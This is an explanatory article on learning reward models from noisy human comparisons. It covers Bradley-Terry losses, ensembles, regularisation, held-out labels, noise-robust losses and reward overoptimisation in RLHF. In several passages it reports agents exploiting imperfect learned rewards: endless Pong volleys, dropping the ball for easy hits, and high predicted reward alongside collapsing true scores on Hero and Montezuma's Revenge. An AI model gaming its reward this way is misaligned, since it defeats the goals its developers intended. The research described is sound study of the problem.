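# Ensembles, regularisation and held-out validation for reward models learned from noisy human labels

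## How is a reward learned from human comparisons, and where do errors enter?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two behaviours or written answers a person would prefer. Developers use reward models to train AI systems towards goals that are hard to write as a formula but easy to recognise, such as a backflip or a good summary. People compare examples, and the network learns to score the ones they chose above the ones they rejected. Developers then train a second system to earn high scores from the network, since asking a person about every attempt would cost too much. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has become a standard way to make language models follow instructions.

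The human judgements, or labels, are few and partly wrong. Developers have tried to make the learned reward model more reliable with methods that mostly predate RLHF. They average several reward models (an ensemble), penalise large weights (L2 regularisation), switch off random units during training (dropout), check the result against labels not used in training (held-out labels), and assume that a fixed share of the labels are random. How much each method can help depends on which errors are present, and errors enter the loop at several points.

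### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the version that later work on language models adopted. One network, the policy, decides what the agent does, and a second, the reward model, scores it. The policy plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise its total score. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the comparisons gathered so far, and its updated scores are used to train the policy further. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The comparisons covered less than 1% of what the agent did, so the policy's training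 relied on the reward model's predictions for the rest.

When the policy is a language model, it writes several responses to a prompt and a person picks the best. The reward model is also a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labelers to rate responses from 1 to 10. They abandoned this because two good labelers would use the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as people got used to the policy's new output. Comparisons don't require labelers to keep a consistent scale.

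### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for option A (for a video clip, the sum of the scores of its individual moments). The model assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the reward margin, r(A) − r(B). Adding 100 to every score would leave the margin unchanged, so developers shift the scores to a mean of zero. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other.

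Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$L = -\left[\mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

with μ equal to 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. Christiano and colleagues threw out pairs that the person could not compare.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. The margin is 1, and the predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is 0.73. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If the margin is 4 instead, the predicted chance of A rises to 0.98. The loss is then 0.018 if the labeler picks A and 4.02 if the labeler picks B, more than two hundred times as much. One accidental wrong label on an easy comparison can therefore change the network more than many correct labels do.

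If a hundred people judged the same pair and 75 of them chose A, the loss would be lowest at a margin of ln 3, about 1.1. Some disagreement is therefore useful under the Bradley-Terry model, because it shows how much better A is. But projects can rarely afford a hundred labels per pair, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, usually collected one. With one label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows, so nothing in the formula stops a large network from becoming nearly certain about every training comparison, including the mislabelled ones.

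### Where the errors come from

Some labels are wrong or conflict with one another. The random-response assumption limits the damage from a mistaken label by capping how confident the predicted choice can be.

A separate problem is that there are too few labels, so the network also fits chance patterns in the sample. L2 regularisation and dropout reduce this overfitting, and testing on held-out labels shows when they have not reduced it enough. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble also helps if its members fit different chance patterns, because some of the resulting errors cancel.

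Errors also enter when the policy changes during training and the reward model has to score clips or answers unlike any that people labelled. Held-out labels drawn from the old behaviour don't reveal these errors. Developers hope that the members of an ensemble will disagree on unfamiliar inputs and so expose them. Otherwise, they rely on fresh labels of the current policy's behaviour, or on a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started.

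### How often people agree

Nobody can observe the true reward, so studies measure how often people agree. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, and Stiennon and colleagues measured it on summaries alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT study, covered a much wider range of requests. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues hired crowdworkers in order to build a simulator of them. More recent figures come from *TaP* (2025), on data for general instruction-following, and *PADMÉ* (2026), on tests for automatic evaluators of AI agents. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes human judgements of which argument is more persuasive. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their judgements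 after three days.

| Study | Who, and on what kind of choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two labelers, best of four (chance: 25%) | 38% sentiment, 46% summaries |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two authors, best of four | 62% sentiment, 61% summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labelers, best of two | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, best of two | 73% |
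| Stiennon and colleagues | Labeler and researcher, best of two | 77% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two labelers | 72.6% (77.3% among labelers who supplied no training data) |
| Dubois and colleagues | One annotator against the majority of three | 66% |
| *TaP* | Two annotators, ties allowed | nearly 80% |
| *PADMÉ* | Three annotators | unanimous on 51% of 150 pairs |
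| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two annotators, best of two | 56.0% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, three days apart | 68.0% (58.6% where the first preference was slight) |

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, summarise the early studies as showing agreement of 60 to 75%. That is a fair summary, though it combines choices between two options with choices among four, and agreement with one person with agreement with a majority. Newer figures fall around the same range (unanimity among three annotators on 51% of pairs means that any two agree about 68% of the time), and the task and the pair being compared both seem to matter more than the year. Stiennon and colleagues saw about 85% agreement when their best labelers judged the easiest comparisons, and about 65% when the weakest compared two samples from a single trained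 policy. Unfortunately, a reward model increasingly has to rank near-identical samples from one policy as training goes on.

The rate at which labelers agree is different from their accuracy. If two labelers each err independently with probability e, they agree (1−e)² + e² of the time, so 72% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 17% each, not 28%. Coste and colleagues start from disagreement rates of around 25% and flip 25% of their labels to add artificial noise, but under this model an error rate of about 15% is enough to produce 25% disagreement. Two labelers with 25% error rates would agree 62.5% of the time, which is near the bottom of the range that Coste and colleagues give, so their noisy condition is harsh but not absurd.

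### What happens when a policy trains on an imperfect score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n responses and the one with the highest score is the output. This changes no weights, whereas reinforcement learning alters the policy itself and can take it much further from its starting point. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. For best-of-n, the formula is ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

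Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it by training a series of policies to optimise an early reward model more and more strongly, then having labelers compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

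The common defence is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a charge for moving away from the starting policy ρ:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy and β the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs, so a summary that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.12 points. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and to keep the text coherent. When they removed it in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the policy produced strings of repeated words.

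Human labels are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised the policy against the proxy and tracked the gold score.

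The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where β is now a fitted constant, not the penalty. For best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held up, so it is more than a curve drawn through old points. Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and going over the same labels four times gave no gain, whereas four times as many labels did. The KL penalty behaved like stopping early: it halted the policy sooner on the same curve and did not lift the curve, though Gao and colleagues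 warn that this could depend on their settings.

The labels in this experiment contained no noise, so bad labels cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues also argue that a simple kind of noise would not cause a fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. The gold score still rises, but only by a fraction Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the rise in the proxy score, or half if the variances are equal. Gao and colleagues expect that the fall comes mainly from the reward model failing on responses outside its training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the labelled examples, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

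This appears to conflict with results from Dubois and colleagues. They saw overoptimisation when they trained on human labels, and on simulated labels from 13 artificial annotators with 25% of the answers flipped, but not on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt. They suspect that variable labels degrade the reward model. Both results could hold if noise makes the peak come earlier, since Dubois and colleagues went up to best-of-1,024 and a cleaner reward model might have peaked later. Neither experiment tested that directly. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly from comparisons. It is less settled how the number of labels affects how far a policy can safely be optimised. *Revisiting scaling laws for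 reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for it, and treats the two budgets separately.

### Uncertainty that more labels remove, and disagreement that they do not

A reward model's prediction for a comparison can be uncertain because its training data contained too few similar comparisons. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. The prediction can also be uncertain because people disagree, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. If people split 60–40, a thousand more labels will measure that split more precisely but won't change it, and the reward margin will stay at about 0.4.

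Most of the disagreement in Stiennon and colleagues' project behaved like slips rather than differences in values. Taking the majority of three labels instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent slips by labelers and researchers, at the rate worked out above, would have raised it to about 78%. Voting would have gained nothing if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which people are evenly split. After the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement reached about 95%. They had also trained the labelers to their own standard, which makes a shared right answer more likely. The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also point to slips, since people who contradict themselves a third of the time within three days are not doing so because their values differ, but that figure rests on only 75 comparisons.

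Ziegler and colleagues note that a labeler often has to choose between an inaccurate summary and an incomplete one, and that averaging more labels does not settle how to trade off these faults. They suggest asking people to describe a fault instead. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety tests of AI in mental health, traces disagreement between experts to the frameworks and norms they work from. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects to treating such differences as measurement error, because a single score then erases acceptable answers.

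An error that leans in one direction is worse than either kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and biased. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. More labels from the same people would only confirm such a bias. Every member of an ensemble would learn it from the shared data, and reproducing it would be scored as accuracy on held-out labels, which have the same bias.

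## What was the 2017 recipe, and what happened when its parts were removed?

Christiano and colleagues combined an ensemble, an L2 penalty, dropout, held-out labels and the random-response assumption in one system. They then trained versions of it with some of these parts removed. These experiments provide limited evidence about how much the stabilising parts matter, mainly because the labels contained no errors.

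### Tasks, labels and results

The system learned fifteen standard tasks. Eight used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a half-cheetah, an ant, a reaching arm, and a single and a double pendulum. The other seven were the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each task has a built-in reward, such as points in a game. Christiano and colleagues hid this reward from the agent and used it to grade the result. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, since an agent could work out from the ending that falling is bad.

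People supplied 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Most were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but one of the researchers labelled the reaching arm and half-cheetah tasks. In parallel runs, a program called the synthetic oracle compared the clips instead. It always chose the clip with the higher true reward and declared a tie when the rewards were equal.

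With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than those agents, which is odd because the labels contain strictly less information than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, in that it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that small changes in the scale of the reward, or a bonus that encourages exploration, might explain the difference.

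The games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the true reward, but on Breakout and Space Invaders it never did. Human labels performed about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work, which concentrated labels on narrow stretches of the game. Only the first two are label noise. The human results come from a single run per task, so the 40% is a rough figure.

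The system also learned some behaviours that had no built-in reward. A hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The removal experiments use only tasks where the agent can be scored with the true reward, so they leave these behaviours out.

### The reward model and its stabilising parts

The reward models were small. For the robots, each was a network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari, the network took in the last four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. It passed them through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, and then through a layer of 64 units to a single output. Each convolutional layer had 16 filters. The Atari network had roughly 65,000 to 215,000 weights, depending on how the layers treat the edges of the image. The smallest reward models that Gao and colleagues later trained on text had 3 million.

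Around these networks, Christiano and colleagues placed the following parts:

- An ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to its own random sample of the comparisons.
- Held-out labels, which made up a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons for each member.
- An L2 penalty, which grew or shrank according to the gap between held-out loss and training loss.
- Dropout, which the published settings list for the Atari networks only.
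- The random-response assumption, with a share of 10%.
- Queries chosen by disagreement: the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people those on which the members' predictions varied most.
- Labels gathered throughout training, at a falling rate.

The fraction 1/e probably comes from how the ensemble members get their data. Each member trains on N comparisons drawn with replacement from the full set of N, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given comparison never appears is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e as N grows. The comparisons a member misses can therefore serve as its held-out labels, without a separate validation set.

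Each member's scores were normalised before averaging. The training loss keeps falling as reward margins grow, so one member can end up with much larger scores than another that ranks clips just as well. Without normalisation, the member with the largest scores would dominate the average.

A quarter of the robot comparisons, and 500 comparisons for each Atari game, came from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell, reaching half its initial level after 2 million frames on the robots and 5 million on Atari. The Atari reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. Although labels were scarce, the system had discarded nearly half of them by the end of a run with 5,500 labels.

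### Removing parts one at a time

Christiano and colleagues compared the full system with six altered versions. They used 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and averaged each curve over five runs. On Atari they used 5,500 synthetic labels and averaged over three runs.

| Version | What it changes | What else differs or stays |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Picks pairs of clips at random | The ensemble stays |
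| No ensemble | Uses one reward model | Queries are random too |
| No online queries | Gathers all labels at the start | 5,000 labels on Atari, not 5,500 |
| No regularisation | Drops the L2 penalty | Dropout stays |
| No segments | Compares single frames instead of clips | Robots only |
| Target | Fits the true total reward of each clip | Two runs on BeamRider, not three |

The paper presents its results as learning curves for each task, without a table of final scores, and comments on only some of them. It calls choosing queries by disagreement a "crude approximation" that made performance worse in some tasks. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) interprets the curves as showing that this method helped on some tasks, made no significant difference on others and did harm on the rest. Later results are somewhat more favourable. *Benchmarks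 and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports an advantage over random queries on a half-cheetah task, and *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs. The method was meant to save labels, but labels were already fairly cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run.

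The text's only comment on the ensemble and the L2 penalty is that early experiments, which it does not report, had found these modifications helpful. Readers have to judge them from the curves. The version without an ensemble also chose its queries at random, because disagreement cannot be measured with a single reward model. The fair comparison is therefore with the random-queries version, which differs from it only in having three reward models instead of one. If the version without an ensemble does worse than the full system on some task, the cause could be the loss of averaging or the loss of chosen queries. If it does better, that could be because choosing queries by disagreement was doing harm on that task.

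The name "no regularisation" is also misleading for Atari, because the network kept dropout. The Atari comparison therefore shows what an L2 penalty adds to a network that already has dropout, and a small difference would not mean that regularisation is useless. The published settings for the robot networks mention no dropout, so on those tasks this version may have had no explicit regularisation left. No version removed dropout by itself. None removed the held-out labels either, although without the L2 penalty there was nothing to adjust with them.

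A bigger limitation is that the oracle's labels contained no errors, so no reward model could overfit to a mistaken label. The experiments could show whether averaging and an L2 penalty help when labels are few or when the agent's behaviour keeps changing, but not whether either helps when labels are wrong. Every version that learned from comparisons also kept the random-response assumption, so the experiments didn't measure how much it hurts with clean labels or helps with noisy ones.

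The experiments also used few runs. Christiano and colleagues note that training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one and varied more between runs. Clarke had the same trouble on CartPole, a far simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, and needed 40 repeats to bring the standard error down. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so for the same spread of results, it is 3.7 times as large with three runs as with 40, and 2.8 times as large with five. A very large effect would still be visible, but I would not conclude much from two curves that lie close together.

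### Labels gathered during training

The text does single out the benefit of gathering labels throughout training. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the agent soon reached situations that the early clips did not contain. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. This is probably because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early comparisons taught the reward model a lot about missing the ball and little about getting it past the opponent.

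This version failed even though it still had three reward models, the L2 penalty, dropout and the random-response assumption, and its labels were free of errors. Held-out labels would not have revealed the failure, because they came from the same early play. This version had 500 fewer labels than the full system had on Atari, but a 9% shortfall is unlikely to explain an agent that never tries to score.

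The kind of feedback requested also had a large effect on the robot tasks. Comparing single frames instead of clips worked much worse, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that matching the full system would have taken significantly more comparisons. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting each clip's total reward, probably because rewards on those tasks vary widely in size. On Atari, where the system clipped rewards to a narrow range, neither prediction target was consistently better.

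### What the sequel kept and dropped

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) built on the same system but dropped the ensemble. It covered nine games: six of the original seven, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns any points. The agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a learned reward, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Most of the labels again came from a synthetic oracle.

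Ibarz and colleagues kept the reward model's layers, the held-out labels, the adjustable L2 penalty, dropout and the assumption that 10% of responses are random. They added random noise to the input images and added a penalty on the square of the predicted rewards, which pulls them towards zero. They also kept every label instead of only the latest 3,000.

Ibarz and colleagues report that they stopped using ensemble disagreement to choose queries because it did no better than picking clips at random and slowed down updates to the reward model. Both reasons concern choosing queries, and they report no comparison between the average of several reward models and a single one, so their decision is weak evidence about averaging. They also did not test removing the L2 penalty or dropout, so their decision to keep both reflects the judgement of experienced researchers rather than a measured benefit.

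Comparing the two systems' scores cannot fill this gap. Without demonstrations, the newer agent scored higher than the older one on Enduro (1,600 against 0) and Breakout (100 against 20), but lower on BeamRider (3,000 against 10,000) and Qbert (5,800 against 13,000). Ibarz and colleagues had also switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm and used 6,800 labels instead of 5,500, and either change could account for differences of this size.

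Demonstrations helped more clearly than any change to the reward model. They typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and without them the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Starting the reward model from layers trained on ordinary photographs slightly reduced the number of labels needed on a few games, while a method for learning from unlabelled frames helped little and made training less stable.

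### How well the reward models fitted

Another reviewer of the 2017 paper had asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Ibarz and colleagues checked this in three ways.

Each tie contributes at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the training loss because the best possible prediction for it is 50–50, so the share of ties in the data sets a lower bound on the average loss. The loss came close to this bound on BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50 to 100% above the bound on Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times the bound on Enduro. Yet the Enduro agent played well. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with speed, so the oracle often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point's difference. The reward model missed many of these distinctions but learned the events that mattered, such as crashes.

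The ratio also exaggerates the problem in games with few ties. The random-response assumption caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%, which adds a loss of at least 0.05 to every comparison that is not a tie. If one label in twenty were a tie, the bound would be 0.035, but the reward model's lowest possible loss would be about 0.083, more than twice the bound.

Next they plotted the learned reward against the game's own reward, over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agreed perfectly, the points would lie on a straight line. Reward models trained on synthetic labels mostly came reasonably close, especially over the longer stretches, because small errors in timing matter less when many steps are added together. Differences in size were harder to learn, since a comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as one between 10 and 100.

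For the last check, they froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better on any game, although a fixed reward model might be expected to be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found behaviour that earned a high score from the reward model but not from the game. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. This is overoptimisation, whose curve Gao and colleagues measured on text four years later.

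The same loopholes did not last in the original runs. Once an agent began to exploit one, clips of the exploit appeared among the comparisons, and the labels corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. As in the Pong example, the L2 penalty and dropout already in use did not prevent the failure, but fresh labels did. However, every reward model in this test was a single network, so an ensemble might have had fewer loopholes.

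### What mistaken labels did

Ibarz and colleagues also ran an experiment that the 2017 work lacked, making the synthetic oracle give wrong answers at various rates and measuring the effect on each game. They used the full 6,800 labels and demonstrations. In their runs with human annotators, they observed mistakes in 5 to 10% of labels. Errors at that rate had only a minor effect on most games but seriously hurt performance on Montezuma's Revenge.

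Montezuma's Revenge rarely gives any reward, so in most pairs both clips earn nothing and the correct label is a tie. Few comparisons are informative, and a handful of errors can outweigh them. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the true score drop for a while during training as the predicted reward rose, particularly when labels were noisy, before new labels corrected the problem.

The 10% assumption fits these error rates only loosely. Someone who picks at random between two clips is right half the time, so if 10% of answers are random, 5% of labels are wrong, which is the bottom of the observed range. The errors were also rarer than the roughly 17% estimated earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. Every noisy run used the L2 penalty, dropout and the random-response assumption together, so the experiment shows that the combination tolerates modest noise on most of these games, but not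 which part was responsible or whether any of them was necessary.

Random mistakes do not fully explain the gap between human and synthetic labels. Human labels did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, although random errors seriously hurt only the last of these. The annotators had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tried to guide the agent anyway. On Breakout and Pong they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. On Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive.

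## How can a reward model allow for mistaken labels?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people almost never get an easy comparison wrong. The chance of picking the worse option is 0.7% at a margin of 5 and about one in 22,000 at a margin of 10. Real annotators make mistakes more often than that, because they misclick or lose concentration even when the answer is obvious. Developers can change the loss function to allow for these mistakes, or try to find and remove the wrong labels. Both approaches are easiest to justify when mistakes are equally likely on every comparison, but people make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others.

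### The random-response assumption

Christiano and colleagues assumed 10% random answers because a rater's chance of error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. A random answer favours A half the time, so the predicted chance becomes

$$\tilde P(A \succ B) = 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.9\,P(A \succ B) = 0.05 + 0.9\,P(A \succ B)$$

The training loss then uses this probability in place of P, which amounts to assuming that 5% of labels flip.

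Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 5 and the labeler picks B. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, that label has a probability of 0.0067 and a loss of 5.01. Under the random-response assumption, its probability is 0.056 and its loss is 2.88. This assumption keeps every label's probability above 0.05, so the loss on a label stays below −ln 0.05, or about 3.00.

The effect on training is larger than these losses suggest. What changes the network is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with the margin. The size of the gradient can be thought of as the label's pull. Write m for the margin in favour of A, and σ(m) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A label for B then pulls the margin down with a strength of

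$$\text{plain: } \sigma(m) \qquad\qquad \text{random-response: } \frac{0.9\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(-m)}$$

The random-response pull peaks at 0.63, at a margin of about 1.5, then falls to 0.44 at a margin of 3, 0.11 at 5 and 0.0008 at 10. The plain pull is 0.99 at a margin of 5. With the random-response version, the network therefore still learns from labels that mildly contradict it, but labels that strongly contradict it have almost no effect.

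This protects the reward model from slips on easy comparisons, but when the model is confidently wrong, it treats a correct label as a slip. About nine such labels are then needed to pull as hard as one would under the plain model. The protection is also weak early in training. At a margin of zero, a label pulls with a strength of 0.45 instead of 0.50, so wrong labels have almost their full effect until the network has learned to separate the two options. The loss on a single label also still falls as the margin grows, so the assumption does not stop a network from memorising its labels.

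A constant error rate also distorts the plain Bradley-Terry model, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this. Suppose A's true score is 3 higher than B's, and B's is 3 higher than C's, so A's is 6 higher than C's. If 5% of labels flip, 90.7% of labels favour A over B, and the same share favour B over C, which gives a margin of 2.28 for each pair. But 94.8% favour A over C, which gives a margin of only 2.90. The model requires margins to add up, so A's margin over C should be 4.56, and no set of scores fits all three results. The random-response assumption, with the right rate, recovers the true margins of 3, 3 and 6.

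### Label smoothing and flip correction

Label smoothing changes the label instead of the predicted probability. With an assumed flip rate ε, the network trains mostly towards the recorded answer and slightly towards the opposite one:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})$$

At ε = 5%, the smoothed loss is lowest when the predicted chance of the label is 95%, which means a margin of ln 19, or 2.94. Smoothing limits overconfidence because the loss rises again beyond that margin, which doesn't happen under the random-response assumption. However, smoothing does very little to reduce the influence of a label that contradicts the reward model. When the model favours the other response by a margin of 5, the loss is 4.76 and its gradient has a magnitude of 0.94, and the loss keeps growing without limit as that margin increases.

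A third option comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. They took their noise model from work by Natarajan and colleagues in 2013 on classifying examples with noisy labels. Their main subject is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same correction applies to reward models. It subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

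$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This works because the corrected loss on noisy labels, averaged over flips, exactly equals the plain loss on clean ones. The recorded label is right with probability 1−ε and wrong with probability ε. In the average over these two cases, the terms for the wrong answer cancel, and the coefficients of the terms for the right answer add up to ((1−ε)² − ε²)/(1−2ε), which equals 1.

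The table compares the methods at an assumed flip rate of 5%. The last column is for a hypothetical pair with a very large number of labels, 5% of them flipped, and a true margin of 2.20, which means that 90% of careful answers favour the better option.

| Loss | Loss when one label contradicts a margin of 5 | Pull of that label | Pull of a label that agrees with a margin of 5 | Margin fitted from many labels |
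|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 5.01 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 1.82 |
| Random-response | 2.88 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing | 4.76 | 0.94 | −0.043 | 1.54 |
| Flip correction | 5.28 | 1.05 | 0.062 | 2.20 |

Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing and the noisy-label likelihood (of which the 2017 formula is a case) are both biased, because their average loss on noisy labels differs from the plain loss on clean labels. This is a serious problem for smoothing, which applies the noise a second time instead of removing it. The flips have already lowered the better option's share of the labels from 90% to 86%, and smoothing lowers the target again, to 82.4%. The objection is much weaker against the random-response assumption, because the loss is still lowest at the true margin when the assumed rate is right, even though its value differs.

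One weakness of flip correction is that the corrected loss has no lower bound. However large the margin already is, the gradient from each label has a magnitude of at least ε/(1−2ε), which is 0.056 at a flip rate of 5% and 2 at a flip rate of 40%. Across many similar comparisons, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. But a large network can memorise individual comparisons, and a wrong label then keeps pushing its own margin in the wrong direction without limit. The method therefore seems riskiest when there are few labels.

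No method recovers the information lost when labels are flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1−2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. That means 1.2 times as many labels at a flip rate of 5%, 4 times at 25%, and 25 times at 40%.

### If the assumed rate is wrong

All of these methods need a value for ε, but developers rarely know the true one. If the true margin is again 2.20 but 15% of labels flip, 78% of labels favour the better option. With enough labels, the fitted margins would be as follows.

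| Loss | Assumed rate 5% | Assumed rate 15% (correct) | Assumed rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-response or flip correction | 1.46 | 2.20 | 3.37 |
| Label smoothing | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The plain model would give a margin of 1.27. If the assumed rate is too low, the random-response assumption and flip correction remove only part of the distortion, which is still an improvement. If it is too high, they exaggerate the margin. At an assumed rate of 22% or more, the fitted margin grows without limit because the formula treats every dissenting label as a mistake. Smoothing errs in the opposite direction, giving a smaller margin as the assumed rate rises. A low rate is therefore sensible for the random-response assumption when the true rate is uncertain, and 5% flips is low for language data.

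In this example, assuming the wrong error rate changes the size of the margins but not the order of the two options. The size matters when a policy trades the reward off against a KL penalty of fixed strength, or when one large margin has to outweigh several small ones. With few labels, assuming the wrong rate can also make the order wrong.

### Experiments with flipped labels

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built six simulated teachers to test how well agents learn from imperfect comparisons. Each teacher compares clips using a known true reward.

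| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Answers as Oracle does, then flips 10% of labels |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither clip earns enough |
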